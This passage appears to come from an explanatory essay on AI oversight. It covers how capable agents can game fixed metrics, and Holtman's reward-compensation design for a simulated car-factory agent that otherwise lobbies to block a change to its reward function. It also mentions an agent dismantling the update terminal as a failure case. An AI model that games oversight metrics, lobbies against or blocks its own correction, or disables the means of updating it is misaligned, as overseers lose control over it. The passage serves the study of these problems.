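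The opposing view is that a capable enough agent will defeat any fixed metric. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one reason, which they link to Campbell's law, the social science counterpart to Goodhart's law. The agent chooses its strategy after seeing the overseer's metric, so it can look for cases where a good reading also serves its own goal. This argument is persuasive when the agent has many ways to act and the metric never changes. It is weaker when the agent has few options or the overseer picks the metric after the agent has acted.

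Changing the metric works only if the agent doesn't interfere. Holtman warns that an agent with a lot to gain will search for loopholes in any penalty for manipulating people, so he tries to remove the gain. When people replace the agent's reward function, his design credits the agent with exactly the difference between the reward it expected under the old function and the reward it expects under the new one. In a version of his simulated car factory, an ordinary agent gives up some production to lobby against a switch to electric cars, and with enough lobbying power it prevents the switch. An agent compensated this way doesn't lobby at any of the eight levels of lobbying power he tested.

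The same compensation could apply when an overseer tightens a power metric. It would require an accurate forecast of the agent's future rewards, which is easy to make in a toy model of a factory but hard for an office agent. The terminal people use to send the update must also stay intact. Holtman lists ways this could fail, including an agent taking the terminal apart for spare parts.
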